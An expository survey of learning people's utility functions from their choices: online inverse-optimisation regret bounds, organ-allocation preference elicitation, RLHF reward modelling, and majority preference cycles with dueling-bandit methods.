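With η = D/(K√T), the right-hand side equals DK√T. Under the usual scaling, a learner that starts from zero has D at most 1 and K at most 2, so its total regret is at most 2√T. After 10,000 rounds this bound is 200, or an average of 0.02 per round. The bound on the total keeps growing with T, even though the average per round shrinks towards zero.

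### From √T to log T

In general online learning problems, no method can guarantee a better rate than √T, but here the person's optimal choices provide extra structure. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel improved the bound to order d⁴ log T, and Gollapudi and colleagues (2021) to order d log T. When T goes from a thousand to a million, √T grows about 32-fold, while log T only doubles. Both methods track a region that could contain the true weights, much like the polytope in the minimax regret calculations, and use its centre as the estimate. Each round adds a constraint, so the computation becomes very slow over many rounds.

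Sakaue and colleagues obtained the d log T bound without storing a region. They used the *online Newton step*, an algorithm that takes shorter steps in directions where it has already received a lot of feedback. Write z for the left-hand side (û − u) · (x − y) in one round, and Z for its total. The algorithm guarantees that, for a suitable constant c,

ηZ − η² × (sum of z²) ≤ c × d log T.

Here z lies between 0 and some maximum B, so the sum of squares is at most BZ. Setting η = 1/(5B) then gives Z ≤ (25/4) × B × c × d log T, and the regret is at most Z. This argument doesn't carry over to most online learning problems, because z can be negative there and the sum of squares can be large even when Z is small.

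### Removing the dependence on time

Gollapudi and colleagues had also proved a regret bound that did not depend on T, but it grew exponentially with the number of attributes, d. It remained unclear whether a bound could be independent of T without growing exponentially in d.

In August 2026, Dewasurendra proved a bound of order d with an improper learner, which can recommend an option that isn't the best for any w. For example, suppose the agency must choose between A, C and a policy H that scores 5.9 for both efficiency and equity. Either A or C has a utility of at least 6 whatever w is, so H is never the best option and a proper learner will never recommend it. But H never falls short of the best option by more than 4.1, while A and C can each fall short by 8. The minimax regret rule picks H, so it is improper in this sense.

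Dewasurendra's learner holds a vote. It takes a large number of possible utility functions and turns each into a test that accepts any option within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 4.2 points, H passes the test for every w, while A and C each pass for about 76% of values, so a vote at that tolerance picks H. The learner pools the votes at many tolerances, from coarse to fine, and recommends the option with the most support. After seeing the person's choice, it makes two changes:

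1. It deletes every test that rejected the person's choice.
2. It doubles the weight of every test that accepted the person's choice but rejected the recommendation.

The recommendation had at least as much support as the person's choice, so the tests that double weigh no more than the tests that disappear, and the total weight never grows. A test based on a utility function very close to the true one always survives, and its weight doubles whenever the learner's loss is more than twice the tolerance. Because one test cannot outweigh the total, this can happen only a limited number of times. The limit is higher for finer tolerances, but the losses involved are smaller, and the sum is of order d.

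The number of tests grows as T raised to a power proportional to d, so the method is impractical except in special cases, such as utilities with only two dimensions.

In September, Cai and colleagues matched the order-d bound with a proper learner that needs only about d² arithmetic operations per round, plus finding the best option under its estimate. Like the online Newton step, their method takes shorter steps in directions it has already explored, but on a different schedule. With a single attribute, the squared step lengths in the online Newton step shrink like 1/t, so their sum grows like log T. In the new method they shrink like 1/t², so their sum stays finite. The proof adds each step's squared length to the regret bound, so log T disappears from the bound.

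### Reaching the lower limit

No learner can guarantee total regret below order √d. Suppose each of the first d rounds offers two options that differ only in one attribute, with values of +1 and −1, and each round uses a new attribute. A coin toss sets the person's weight on each attribute to 1/√d or −1/√d. Earlier rounds don't help the learner guess the next sign, so it is wrong half the time. A wrong guess adds 2/√d to the regret, so the expected regret is 1/√d per round and √d over the d rounds.

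This limit arises because the learner must guess before it gets any information about an attribute, not because the utilities are hidden. Cai and colleagues show that the limit still applies if the learner finds out the exact size of its loss after every round.

Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reached order √d in late September with another improper learner. It chooses a mix of options from pairwise scores, as follows:

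1. For every pair of available options, compute a score for how strongly past choices favour one over the other. Swapping the two options reverses the sign.
2. Find probabilities for the options such that no single option has a positive average score against the mix. A linear program does this.
3. Draw the recommendation at random with those probabilities.
4. After the person chooses, update the scores by comparing their choice with every option in the mix.

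Suppose the scores favour B over A by 2, C over B by 1, and A over C by 1. These scores form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. The learner recommends A and B with probability 1/4 each and C with probability 1/2. Against this mix, A scores −2 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 = 0, and the same calculation gives 0 for B and C. Such a mix always exists, for the same reason that a von Neumann winner does. The learner never maximises an estimate of the person's utility.

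The scores come from large matrices at several levels of accuracy. The true weights appear only in the proof, where each matrix comparison has the same sign as the true difference in utility. Sakaue's bound is 2²¹√d, or about two million times √d, but Sakaue did not try to reduce the constant. The number of optimisations needed per round may also grow exponentially with d, and Sakaue left open whether a fast algorithm could match the rate.

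In *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) answered this in October with a proper learner whose total regret is below 13√d. They started from the method of Cai and colleagues, which takes such short steps that the estimate can need about d rounds just to cover its initial distance from the true weights. Longer steps fix this but require the learner to shorten later steps more sharply in directions it has explored. If those reductions were permanent, an estimate with ten or more attributes might never reach the true weights, even if every step pointed in the right direction.

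The solution is to make the reductions temporary. The learner cancels each one, and takes longer steps again, once the estimate has moved far enough in that direction from where it was when the learner made the reduction. The proof shows that the gain from a cancelled reduction offsets the regret it adds, and that the number of attributes limits the regret added by those that remain.

These proofs are very recent, and AI systems did much of the work on them. Cai and colleagues report that an automated system produced their main proof, and so do Gupta and colleagues. Sakaue developed his result in discussions with a language model. Gupta and colleagues also report checking all their results in Lean, a programming language for verifying proofs, and Sakaue reports using it to check his main theorems.

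### Whether dropping the estimate helps

Twice in 2026, an improper learner was the first to reach a new rate, and a proper learner matched it within weeks using much less computation. The table gives the guarantees for 17 attributes, the number in the Los Angeles housing study, under the usual scaling.

| Learner | Type | Order of total regret | Limit for d = 17 | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
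| Bärmann and colleagues | Proper | √T | 200 after 10,000 rounds | Low |
| Sakaue and colleagues | Proper | d log T | No explicit constant | Low |
| Dewasurendra | Improper | d | 162 | Exponential in d |
| Cai and colleagues | Proper | d | 353 | Low |
| Sakaue | Improper | √d | 8.6 million | Exponential in d |
| Gupta and colleagues | Proper | √d | 53 | Moderate |
| Lower limit for any learner | | √d | 4.1 | |

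For a fixed linear utility, dropping the estimate therefore no longer gives a better worst-case rate. The table also shows that comparing bounds by order alone can mislead. Gradient descent has the worst rate, but its guarantee is stronger than Gupta and colleagues' for about the first 690 rounds. Dewasurendra's limit is less than half of Cai and colleagues', though both are of order d.

Improper learning may still help when utility isn't linear. The proper learners' proofs rely on linear utility, but Dewasurendra's vote also gives finite bounds for some neural networks, and these bounds grow roughly with the number of parameters. The vote would be far too slow for a network of any realistic size. In a test on film ratings from ten people, Dewasurendra's learner had a lower average loss than a proper baseline, but each person's utility had only two dimensions.

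Keeping an estimate of the utility function is also very different from recovering it. Gupta and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that the estimate stays within about 1.46 of the true weights, and the starting estimate of zero is at most 1 away. The estimate can therefore end up further from the true weights than it started, even though total regret stays below 13√d. For instance, if the options offered together never differ in some attribute, the choices contain no information about its weight, and an error in that weight adds no regret. The best method known for this problem keeps a utility estimate as a means of choosing well, which is how Abbeel and Ng used their reward functions.

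### What the guarantees assume

The bounds require feedback in every round, and they require the person's utility to be linear in the listed attributes and to stay the same throughout. They limit total regret but not when the losses happen. An attribute that first matters in round 10,000 can cause a loss then, so the bounds give little assurance about the first decision after feedback stops.

A finite total regret also allows infinitely many mistakes, as long as they become small enough. Kitaoka's *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) shows that the number of mistakes is finite too in a narrower setting, where attributes take whole-number values within fixed limits, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and there is always a single best option.

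The most doubtful assumption is that the person always picks their best option. When they don't, Sakaue and colleagues compare the learner's recommendations with what the person actually chose. They point out that no method can guarantee a small loss compared with the best options, because someone who picks the same uninformative option every time teaches the learner nothing.

Let Δ be the total amount by which the person's choices fall short of their best options. Sakaue and colleagues obtained a regret bound of order d log T + √(Δ × d log T) by running several copies of the online Newton step with different learning rates. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) improved this to order √d + d^(1/4) × √Δ. Neither method requires Δ as an input.

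The square root matters when people make small mistakes all the time. Suppose there are d = 16 attributes and the person loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, so Δ is 100. Ignoring constants, the new bound is 4 + 2 × 10 = 24, so the learner loses at most about 24 more than the person. Its total loss compared with the best options is the person's loss plus this extra loss, which is at most of order √d + Δ.

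Cai and colleagues require only that each choice be at least as good for the person as the recommendation, even if it is not the best available. Their original bound then still holds for regret measured against the person's actual choices. If some choices are worse than the recommendation, by a total of C, the bound becomes order d + C, but the learner must know an upper limit on C in advance. Otherwise, misleading choices could push the estimate far from the truth, and the learner's steps would by then be too short to bring it back. Gupta and colleagues outline an extension in which the learner can lengthen its steps again, which gives a bound of order √d + C without requiring the learner to know C.

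Random errors can be easier to handle than persistent ones. Sakaue's November paper also considers a learner that predicts the utility of an option and is told only whether its prediction was too high or too low. Each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The expected total error is of order √d/(1 − 2p)² however many rounds there are, whereas regret from noisy duels between options keeps growing. This limit is four times as large as with perfect answers if 25% of the answers are wrong, and a hundred times as large if 45% are.

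### Learning from improvements

People often improve on a suggestion without finding the best option. Someone using a search engine might skip the top result and click on the third. The click shows that the third result is better for them than the first, but other pages on the web might be better still. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) call learning from such improvements *coactive learning*. They assume that the person's choice closes at least a fraction α of the gap in utility between the recommendation and the best option. For the official with w = 0.4, moving from A to C raises utility from 5.2 to 6.8. The best available option has utility 7, so the move closes 1.6 of a gap of 1.8, or 89%.

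Their basic algorithm starts with the estimate v at zero, recommends the option that maximises v, and adds y − x to v after each round. A short proof shows why it works, again with all lengths at most 1:

1. Each update changes |v|² by 2v · (y − x) + |y − x|². The first term is never positive, because x maximises v, and the second is at most 4. After T rounds, |v| is therefore at most 2√T.
2. The final v is the sum of all the updates, so u · v equals the person's total improvement in utility. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most |u| × |v|, and so at most 2√T.
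3. Regret in each round is at most the improvement divided by α. Total regret is therefore at most 2√T/α.

The proof does not assume that y is the best option. If an official always closes half the gap to the best policy, the regret is at most twice the bound for an official who always finds the best policy. When some improvements are smaller than α requires, Shivaswamy and Joachims add the total shortfall, divided by α, to the bound.

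The 2026 proper learner of Gupta and colleagues gives a considerably stronger result. It works even when each choice is merely at least as good as the recommendation, and it keeps the total improvement below 13√d. Dividing this bound by α, as in the last step above, shows that total regret stays below 13√d/α for any number of rounds.

The condition on α is hardest to meet when people defer to the system. If the official approves A out of habit although B would be better for her, the improvement is zero, so α would have to be zero. Her approval gives the learner no reason to change its estimate. Its regret measured against her actual choices is zero, but she loses 1.8 every month.

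## Recovering the utility function first and optimising it afterwards

An online learner can keep its total regret small even as its estimate of the weights moves further from their true values. People who favour utility recovery want an accurate estimate because they plan to use it for more than the next choice.

### The case for recovery

Zilberstein and colleagues argue for recovering the utility function first because people can say what they want an organ allocation system to achieve, such as more years of life or fewer deaths on the waiting list, but are much less able to say which allocation rule would achieve it. A computer can search for that rule. The regret method in the Los Angeles housing study could only recommend one of 25 policies drawn up in advance. With a utility function, an optimiser can search policies that nobody has compared or even written down.

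A recovered utility function can also be reused when donor supply or clinical practice changes the set of achievable policies, whereas Zilberstein and colleagues argue that a regret bound for one option set generally doesn't transfer to another. If the estimated utility of every outcome is within ε of its true utility, the option with the highest estimate is overrated by at most ε and the best option is underrated by at most ε. Choosing the option with the highest estimate therefore gives a regret of at most 2ε, whatever the options are.

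A list of weights has two further advantages. An agency can average the weights of many people into one objective. Officials can also inspect the weights, so one who thinks a weight of 0.04 on transport distance is too low can question it, or change it and rerun the optimiser without repeating the survey.

### How many questions it takes

Finding w takes more questions than the two that settled the choice between housing policies A, B and C. The agency can ask the official about hypothetical trades. If she would give up one point of equity for one point of efficiency, her w is above 0.5. If she would give up three points of equity for one of efficiency, it is above 0.75. The agency can choose each trade to test whether w is above the midpoint of its remaining range, so that each answer halves the range. Five answers narrow w to a range 1/32 wide. If the agency then uses the midpoint of that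 range as its estimate, its regret will be at most about 0.3 on any list of policies scored out of ten.

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) extends this halving to d attributes. Its algorithm works through the weights one direction at a time, choosing pairs of hypothetical options so that each answer rules out about half of the remaining range in that direction. It stops when the possible weights fit in a box whose centre is within ε of every point in the box. If the answers contain no errors, this takes on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions.

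No method can do much better, as Zilberstein and colleagues prove by counting:

1. Each question allows three answers (the first option, the second, or no preference), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different records.
2. There are at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) lists of weights so far apart that no estimate is within ε of two of them, where c does not depend on ε.
3. If there are more such lists than records, two lists must produce the same record, and the estimate will be wrong for at least one of them.

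Q must therefore be at least of order d log(1/ε). At this rate, halving the error in the weights requires only a fixed number of extra questions per attribute.

This favourable result depends on the utility function being linear. Zilberstein and colleagues also consider utility functions that are only *monotone*, meaning that more of a desirable attribute never makes an outcome worse. For example, two people might each have a private list of acceptable combinations, each combination being high scores on a particular half of the attributes. Six attributes give 20 possible combinations, and 20 attributes give 184,756. No available outcome delivers two combinations at once, so pleasing both people means finding a combination that is on both lists. Results in communication theory imply that this can take a number of questions proportional to the number of combinations, which grows exponentially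 with the number of attributes, d.

That bound is for finding the exact maximum of the two people's total utility in the worst case. It does not cover approximate solutions, and it applies equally to methods that never estimate a utility function. It is therefore a reason to assume some structure, such as linearity, rather than an objection to recovery in particular.

### Asking about outcomes instead of patients

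The US allocates donor lungs with a weighted score of attributes such as medical urgency and distance, and it is considering a similar system for hearts. To set the weights, transplant authorities ask people which of two attributes should count for more. Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions mix up means and ends. For example, giving hearts to the most urgent patients prevents deaths on the waiting list, but very sick recipients may not live long after the operation. Someone weighing urgency against other attributes must guess at these effects as well as decide how much they matter.

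The study's own participants compared hypothetical results for the whole transplant system, described by six outcomes. In one comparison, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A. It also meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged communities. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

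This format doesn't let people express views about the means themselves. Someone might think the patient who has waited longest should come first even if another rule would save more lives, but none of the six outcomes captures that view.

### Cutting and sieving

The elicitation algorithm has two phases. The first is a *cutting-plane method*, which uses the centre of the region of possible weights as its estimate, as some of the online learners do. It then picks two outcome profiles that are equally good under that estimate but differ in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. The participant chooses between them, and either answer rules out part of the region. The method works quickly at first but can stall when high accuracy is required, and nobody has proved an upper limit on the number of questions it needs.

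The second phase, called *sieving*, relies on a geometric fact. Among all outcome profiles of length 1, the one with the highest utility points in the same direction as the weights. Finding a person's favourite profile therefore reveals their weights. The algorithm starts with a fine grid of profiles (millions of them in this study) and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a small random sample of the remaining profiles and add the best one found so far.
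2. Have the participant rank the sample through pairwise comparisons.
3. Delete every other profile that, given this ranking, cannot beat the best one in the sample.

The last step needs no further questions. With linear utility, someone who prefers p to q must also prefer any profile y to y + (q − p), so the algorithm can delete the latter without showing it to anyone. Each round deletes at least half of the profiles on average. The expected number of questions is at most of order d² log²(1/ε), times a smaller logarithmic factor. Starting with up to 30 cutting-plane questions lets the algorithm delete many profiles before sieving begins.

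Zilberstein and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated people with six random weights. Sieving alone needed over 100 questions for high accuracy, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. Combining the two took fewer questions than either alone, and about as many as the halving method of Ge and colleagues.

It also needed fewer questions than minimax regret, though not at minimax regret's usual task. To make the two comparable, Zilberstein and colleagues defined regret over all profiles of length 1, so that regret could be small only if the weights were accurate. The result doesn't show that a regret method would need more questions to choose from a fixed list of policies.

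### The participants and their weights

The team circulated the survey among academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, answering between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Another 22 quit, after about eight questions on average. The weights therefore describe a small and unusually educated group, since 14 of the 26 had doctorates, and those who finished may also have been more patient than those who quit.

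Each participant then answered ten more randomly chosen questions as a check. The recovered weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding the "too close to call" responses. Zilberstein and colleagues also report 93.6%, but this is a less direct measure because it counts a wrong prediction as correct if the estimated difference in utility is no more than 0.1.

To test whether a more flexible model would predict better, they gave three language models the participants' earlier answers and written explanations. The test included only the 13 people who had explained at least one choice. The linear weights predicted 82.3% of this group's 130 answers. The language models predicted between 64.6% and 73.1% on their own, and at most 79.2% when the prompt included the linear model's weights and prediction. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is four answers, and two of the language models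 were small (GPT-5.4 mini and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters). The test gives some support to linear weights as a practical summary, but it is weak evidence that people's utilities really are linear.

The next step was to average the 26 sets of weights. If each person's utility is a weighted sum, the average of their utilities is a weighted sum with the average weights, so maximising that sum maximises average utility. If everyone's weights are accurate to within ε, the average weights are too. But averaging requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and it hides disagreement. For example, the average weight on transplants for patients who are biologically hard to match was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16.

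### The optimised policy

The researchers then looked for a policy that scores well on the averaged utility. They ran an optimiser on records from January to March 2019, giving it data on later events so that it could find the best allocation, and trained a neural network to imitate its decisions without that data. They tested the network in a simulation based on records from April to December 2019. The table compares it with current US policy, a "greedy" rule that gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years, and the best allocation in hindsight.

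| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
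| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Miles per heart (fewer is better) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Elicited utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Ratio to best in hindsight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The main result is the *competitive ratio*, a policy's utility divided by the best utility achievable in hindsight. It is 0.95 for the optimised policy and 0.66 for the current one. Both ratios are calculated with the elicited utility, so they measure only how well each policy maximises that estimate. The optimised policy could score 0.95 even if the estimated weights badly misrepresented what the participants want, or what patients or the public want.

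The greedy rule reaches 0.92 without using the survey, so most of the improvement over current policy comes from pursuing life years at all. The survey's effect is clearer in the transplant rates. Compared with the greedy rule, the optimised policy raises the rate by 5.4 percentage points for disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 for hard-to-match patients, but yields 0.11 fewer life years per heart.

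The advantage over current policy also depends less on the weights than one might expect from the ratios. The optimised policy does better on five of the six outcomes, so anyone who gives little weight to transport distance would prefer it if the simulation is accurate. That accuracy depends in particular on the statistical model used to estimate life years, which predicts how long patients would live with and without a transplant.

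### How well people fit the assumptions

The guarantees assume that utility is linear, preferences are stable and answers are accurate or nearly so. Zilberstein and colleagues tested the assumption about accuracy by adding a random error of up to δ to the simulated comparisons. With δ at 0.1, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35. This was up to seven times the target of 0.05, but 30% less than the error of the halving method. When every profile of length 1 is available, an error of 0.35 in the weights lowers utility by only about 0.06 from a maximum of 1.

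Noise is a particular problem for sieving, because an inference that combines many slightly wrong comparisons can be very wrong. The algorithm therefore limits how much weight an inference can give the comparisons. With the limit Zilberstein and colleagues chose, a deleted profile can be better than its replacement by at most 4δ plus a small tolerance. However, each round may then delete fewer profiles, and the proven bound on the number of questions no longer automatically holds.

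Ge and colleagues deal with noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer, which can require a very large number of answers. Suppose that utilities run from 0 to 1 and a person follows the Bradley–Terry model with scores equal to those utilities. She would pick the best possible outcome over the worst only 73% of the time, and finding six weights to within 0.05 would take on the order of 32,000 answers, ignoring constants. With a tenth of the noise, it would take about 320. Repetition also works only if the errors are independent, and someone who hears the same question again may remember her last answer.

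In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how consistent people are by asking them which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which recurred throughout. In the larger of two studies, with 82 participants, people gave the same answer at least 99% of the time to questions on which nearly everyone agreed. On controversial questions, participants across the two studies departed from their own usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Accidental choices explain little of this, because the larger study asked participants to confirm every choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

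People changed their answers more often on questions they found difficult. This fits the assumption that errors are most common when options are nearly tied, but it creates a problem for efficient elicitation, because the cutting-plane method picks profiles that look equally good under its current estimate, and people are likely to answer these comparisons least reliably.

Some of the instability may also come from people changing how they decide, rather than from noise. Boerstler and colleagues found that models fitted to different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions. Four of the participants interviewed for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) formed their preferences partly by answering the questions. While explaining their reasoning, they changed their minds about whether a feature mattered, two of them about whether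 a patient's dependants should count.

The same interviews cast doubt on linearity. Some participants used a points system, which resembles a weighted sum, but others decided by one prominent feature, and a few had no clear strategy. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulates an algorithm fitting linear weights to the choices of a person who follows a short decision tree, such as "choose the patient with dependants, unless the other one has waited over five years". At best, the algorithm finds the closest linear approximation, and its prediction error stays relatively high. In the paper's other simulations, choosing questions adaptively still worked better than choosing them at random when the noise was small, but it could work worse when preferences were very unstable.

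These findings suggest two reasons why the heart study's weights failed to predict 20% of clear preferences. The participants' utilities may not have been linear, or their answers may have been inconsistent, in which case no fixed utility function would have predicted them all. Asking some questions twice would help to distinguish between these explanations.

### Reward models

RLHF applies the same strategy on a much larger scale. It pools comparisons from many people and treats their inconsistencies as Bradley–Terry noise. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, set out the pipeline. Labellers see a prompt x with two responses and choose the better one. Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y, and let σ be the logistic function. Training looks for the scores that minimise

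loss = −average of log σ(r(x, preferred response) − r(x, rejected response)).

This is the maximum-likelihood fit, because σ of the score difference is the model's probability for the labeller's choice. In a neural network, each comparison changes the scores in proportion to how unexpected the choice was. If the preferred response scores 0.4 lower than the rejected one, the labeller's choice had a probability of 40%, and the correction is large. If it scores 3 higher, the probability is 95% and the correction is small.

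The next step trains the language model's policy φ to maximise

average reward − γ × KL(φ, φ₀).

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) measures how much the policy's response probabilities differ from those of the initial model φ₀, and γ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. Suppose the initial model gives two responses equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher. With γ = 1, the optimal policy picks that response 73% of the time, and with γ = 0.1 it does so almost always. The penalty limits the damage from errors in the learned reward, which tend to be worst for responses unlike those that people compared. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, though Scheid and colleagues point out that it still learns a reward implicitly.

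Scheid and colleagues also provide one of the best theoretical arguments for recovery by showing that it can be nearly optimal even when the goal is low regret. They assume that the reward is linear in d known features and that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Their method chooses T informative pairs in advance, fits the reward by maximum likelihood and picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Its largest regret over all prompts is of order d/√T, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can guarantee a better rate, whether or not it estimates a reward.

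Regret falls much more slowly when answers contain errors. Halving it takes four times as many comparisons, whereas with error-free answers it takes only a fixed number of extra questions per attribute. The theorem also holds only for at least d² comparisons, which is a million with 1,000 features, while Scheid and colleagues put the usual size of a dataset between 1,000 and 100,000.

The choice of pairs matters as well as their number. Comparing two nearly identical excellent responses reveals little about the reward, so the pairs with the best responses are not always the most informative. Scheid and colleagues say that developers usually sample several responses from the initial model and pick two at random. Ge and colleagues describe the practice more favourably, as careful curation that resembles active elicitation.

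Ge and colleagues also show that recovery can fail badly when the learner cannot choose the pairs. Suppose every comparison in the data includes one option that is better on all attributes, such as a housing policy that scores 9 for efficiency and 6 for equity against one that scores 5 for both. An official who makes no mistakes will choose the first policy whatever her w is, so no amount of such data reveals w. If she makes mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, her error rate does reveal w, because it depends on the gap in utility between the two policies, which is 1 + 3w. Without that assumption about errors, a model could predict every further comparison of this kind correctly and still contain no information about how she would trade efficiency against equity.

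## Whether there is a single utility function to recover

RLHF treats disagreement between people as random error. But people who want different things aren't making errors, and their pooled preferences may not fit any utility function.

### A cycle among the housing policies

Suppose a panel of officials has to choose between policies A, B and C. The policies now also have scores for speed, meaning how soon people move in. A scores 6, B scores 0 and C scores 8. The officials fall into three groups.

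| Share of panel | Weights | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Efficiency only | 10 | 7 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 35% | Efficiency 0.4, equity 0.6 | 5.2 | 7 | 6.8 | B, C, A |
| 25% | Speed only | 6 | 0 | 8 | C, A, B |

Each official has a linear utility function and never makes a mistake. But 65% of the panel prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A single utility function that matched these majorities would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

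The cycle depends on the third attribute. If the officials differed only in w, the official with the median w would be in the majority on every comparison, so the majority's preferences would be as consistent as hers.

A *preference matrix* lists all the comparisons. Each entry below is the share of the panel that prefers the row's policy minus the share that prefers the column's.

| | A | B | C |
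|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.3 | 0 | +0.5 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |

If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison, it predicts that A beats B 48% of the time, B beats C 58% and C beats A 43%. All three predictions are about 17 percentage points too low, two of them give the wrong majority, and more data would not correct these errors.

### Choosing a winner

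A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option more than half the time, and the panel has none. The *Copeland winner* is the option that wins the most pairwise contests, but each policy wins one, so they all tie.

The *Borda winner* is the option with the best chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. A's chance is the average of 65% and 40%, or 52.5%. B's is 55% and C's is 42.5%, so B is the Borda winner, even though 65% of the panel prefers A to B.

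The von Neumann winner is a mix that chooses policies A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. From the matrix, the mix's average margin is 0.2c − 0.3b against A, 0.3a − 0.5c against B, and 0.5b − 0.2a against C. All three are zero when a = 0.5, b = 0.2 and c = 0.3, so no policy beats this mix more than half the time. B gets the smallest probability because its Borda score comes mostly from its large win over C, which doesn't help it against A.

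Dudík and colleagues prove that such a mix always exists by treating the choice as a game between two players. Each player picks an option. The first player gains the margin by which their option is preferred to the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount.

1. Let v be the largest average payment that the first player can guarantee by mixing options. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that the second player has a mix that never pays more than v on average.
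2. If the first player used that same mix, the roles would be reversed, and the average payment would never be below −v.
3. The first player cannot guarantee more than v, so −v is at most v, and v is at least zero.

The first player's best mix therefore beats or ties every option. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only von Neumann winner.

Dudík and colleagues object to the Borda and Copeland winners because duplicate options can change them. Adding an exact copy of B to the list raises A's chance of beating a random rival to 56.7% and lowers B's to 53.3%, so A becomes the Borda winner. In the von Neumann winner, B and its copy just share B's 20%. Duplicates matter when choosing policies because a large set of candidates may contain many that behave identically.

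### Learning from duels

In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner doesn't know the preference matrix. In each round it picks two options and observes which one wins. For instance, a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods and record which method's results people click on.

*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (Hilgendorf, 2018) describes two ways to measure regret when there is a single best option. *Strong regret* adds up how far both chosen options fall short of the best, and *weak regret* counts only the better of the two. If the best option beats two others 65% and 60% of the time, they fall short by 0.15 and 0.10 (the excess over 50%), so a round that compares them has a strong regret of 0.25 and a weak regret of 0.10. Weak regret suits cases where a person can ignore the worse option.

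Dudík and colleagues use a definition that doesn't require a single best option. If the learner picks aₜ and bₜ in round t, and P is the preference matrix, then

regret = max over π of ½ × sum over t of [P(π, aₜ) + P(π, bₜ)].

Here π is a fixed option, or a fixed policy when the right option depends on context. If this regret grows more slowly than T, no fixed choice does better on average than the learner's picks in the long run.

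The table gives the main bounds for K options over T rounds, where ε is the probability that the best option beats the second best, minus one half.

| Assumption about preferences | Measure | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| A concave utility function over a d-dimensional set of options | Strong regret | T^(3/4) × √d |
| A complete ranking of the options | Strong or weak regret | (K/ε) × log T |
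| A Condorcet winner | Weak regret | Constant in T |
| None, with the Borda winner as the standard | Weak regret | √(KT log K) |
| None, with the von Neumann winner as the standard | Dudík and colleagues' regret | √(KT log K) |

The last bound comes from a simple method called *sparring*. Two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm play against each other, and each tries to pick an option that beats the other's. If each copy's regret as a player is at most R, then for any fixed option π,

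sum of P(π, bₜ) ≤ sum of P(aₜ, bₜ) + R, and

sum of P(π, aₜ) ≤ sum of P(bₜ, aₜ) + R.

When we add these two lines, P(aₜ, bₜ) and P(bₜ, aₜ) cancel, so the learner's regret is at most R. Standard bandit algorithms have an R of order √(KT log K), even against an opponent that adapts. Dudík and colleagues' version for problems with context has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, but the time and memory it needs grow in proportion to that number.

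### Policies that act over time

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows how existing reinforcement learning algorithms can learn policies from comparisons. It gives one method for preferences that come from a reward function and another for arbitrary preferences.

When a reward function exists, their method keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. Each time the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for some behaviour, the method checks whether the functions in the set give it roughly the same value. If they do, the method returns that value without new comparisons. If not, people compare the behaviour with a fixed reference many times, and the method turns the win rate into a reward and updates the set. The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with a known reward, and the number of comparisons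 doesn't grow with the amount of experience.

However, the bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns differences in reward into probabilities. With a logistic curve, 1/α² is about 26 if people compare single steps with rewards between 0 and 1. If they compare long stretches of behaviour whose returns can differ by 10, 1/α² is about 485 million, because people answer almost the same way whether the gap is 9 or 10. Wang and colleagues also prove that even error-free answers can leave the best policy undetermined, because the order of the outcomes is not enough to decide between a certain outcome and a gamble.

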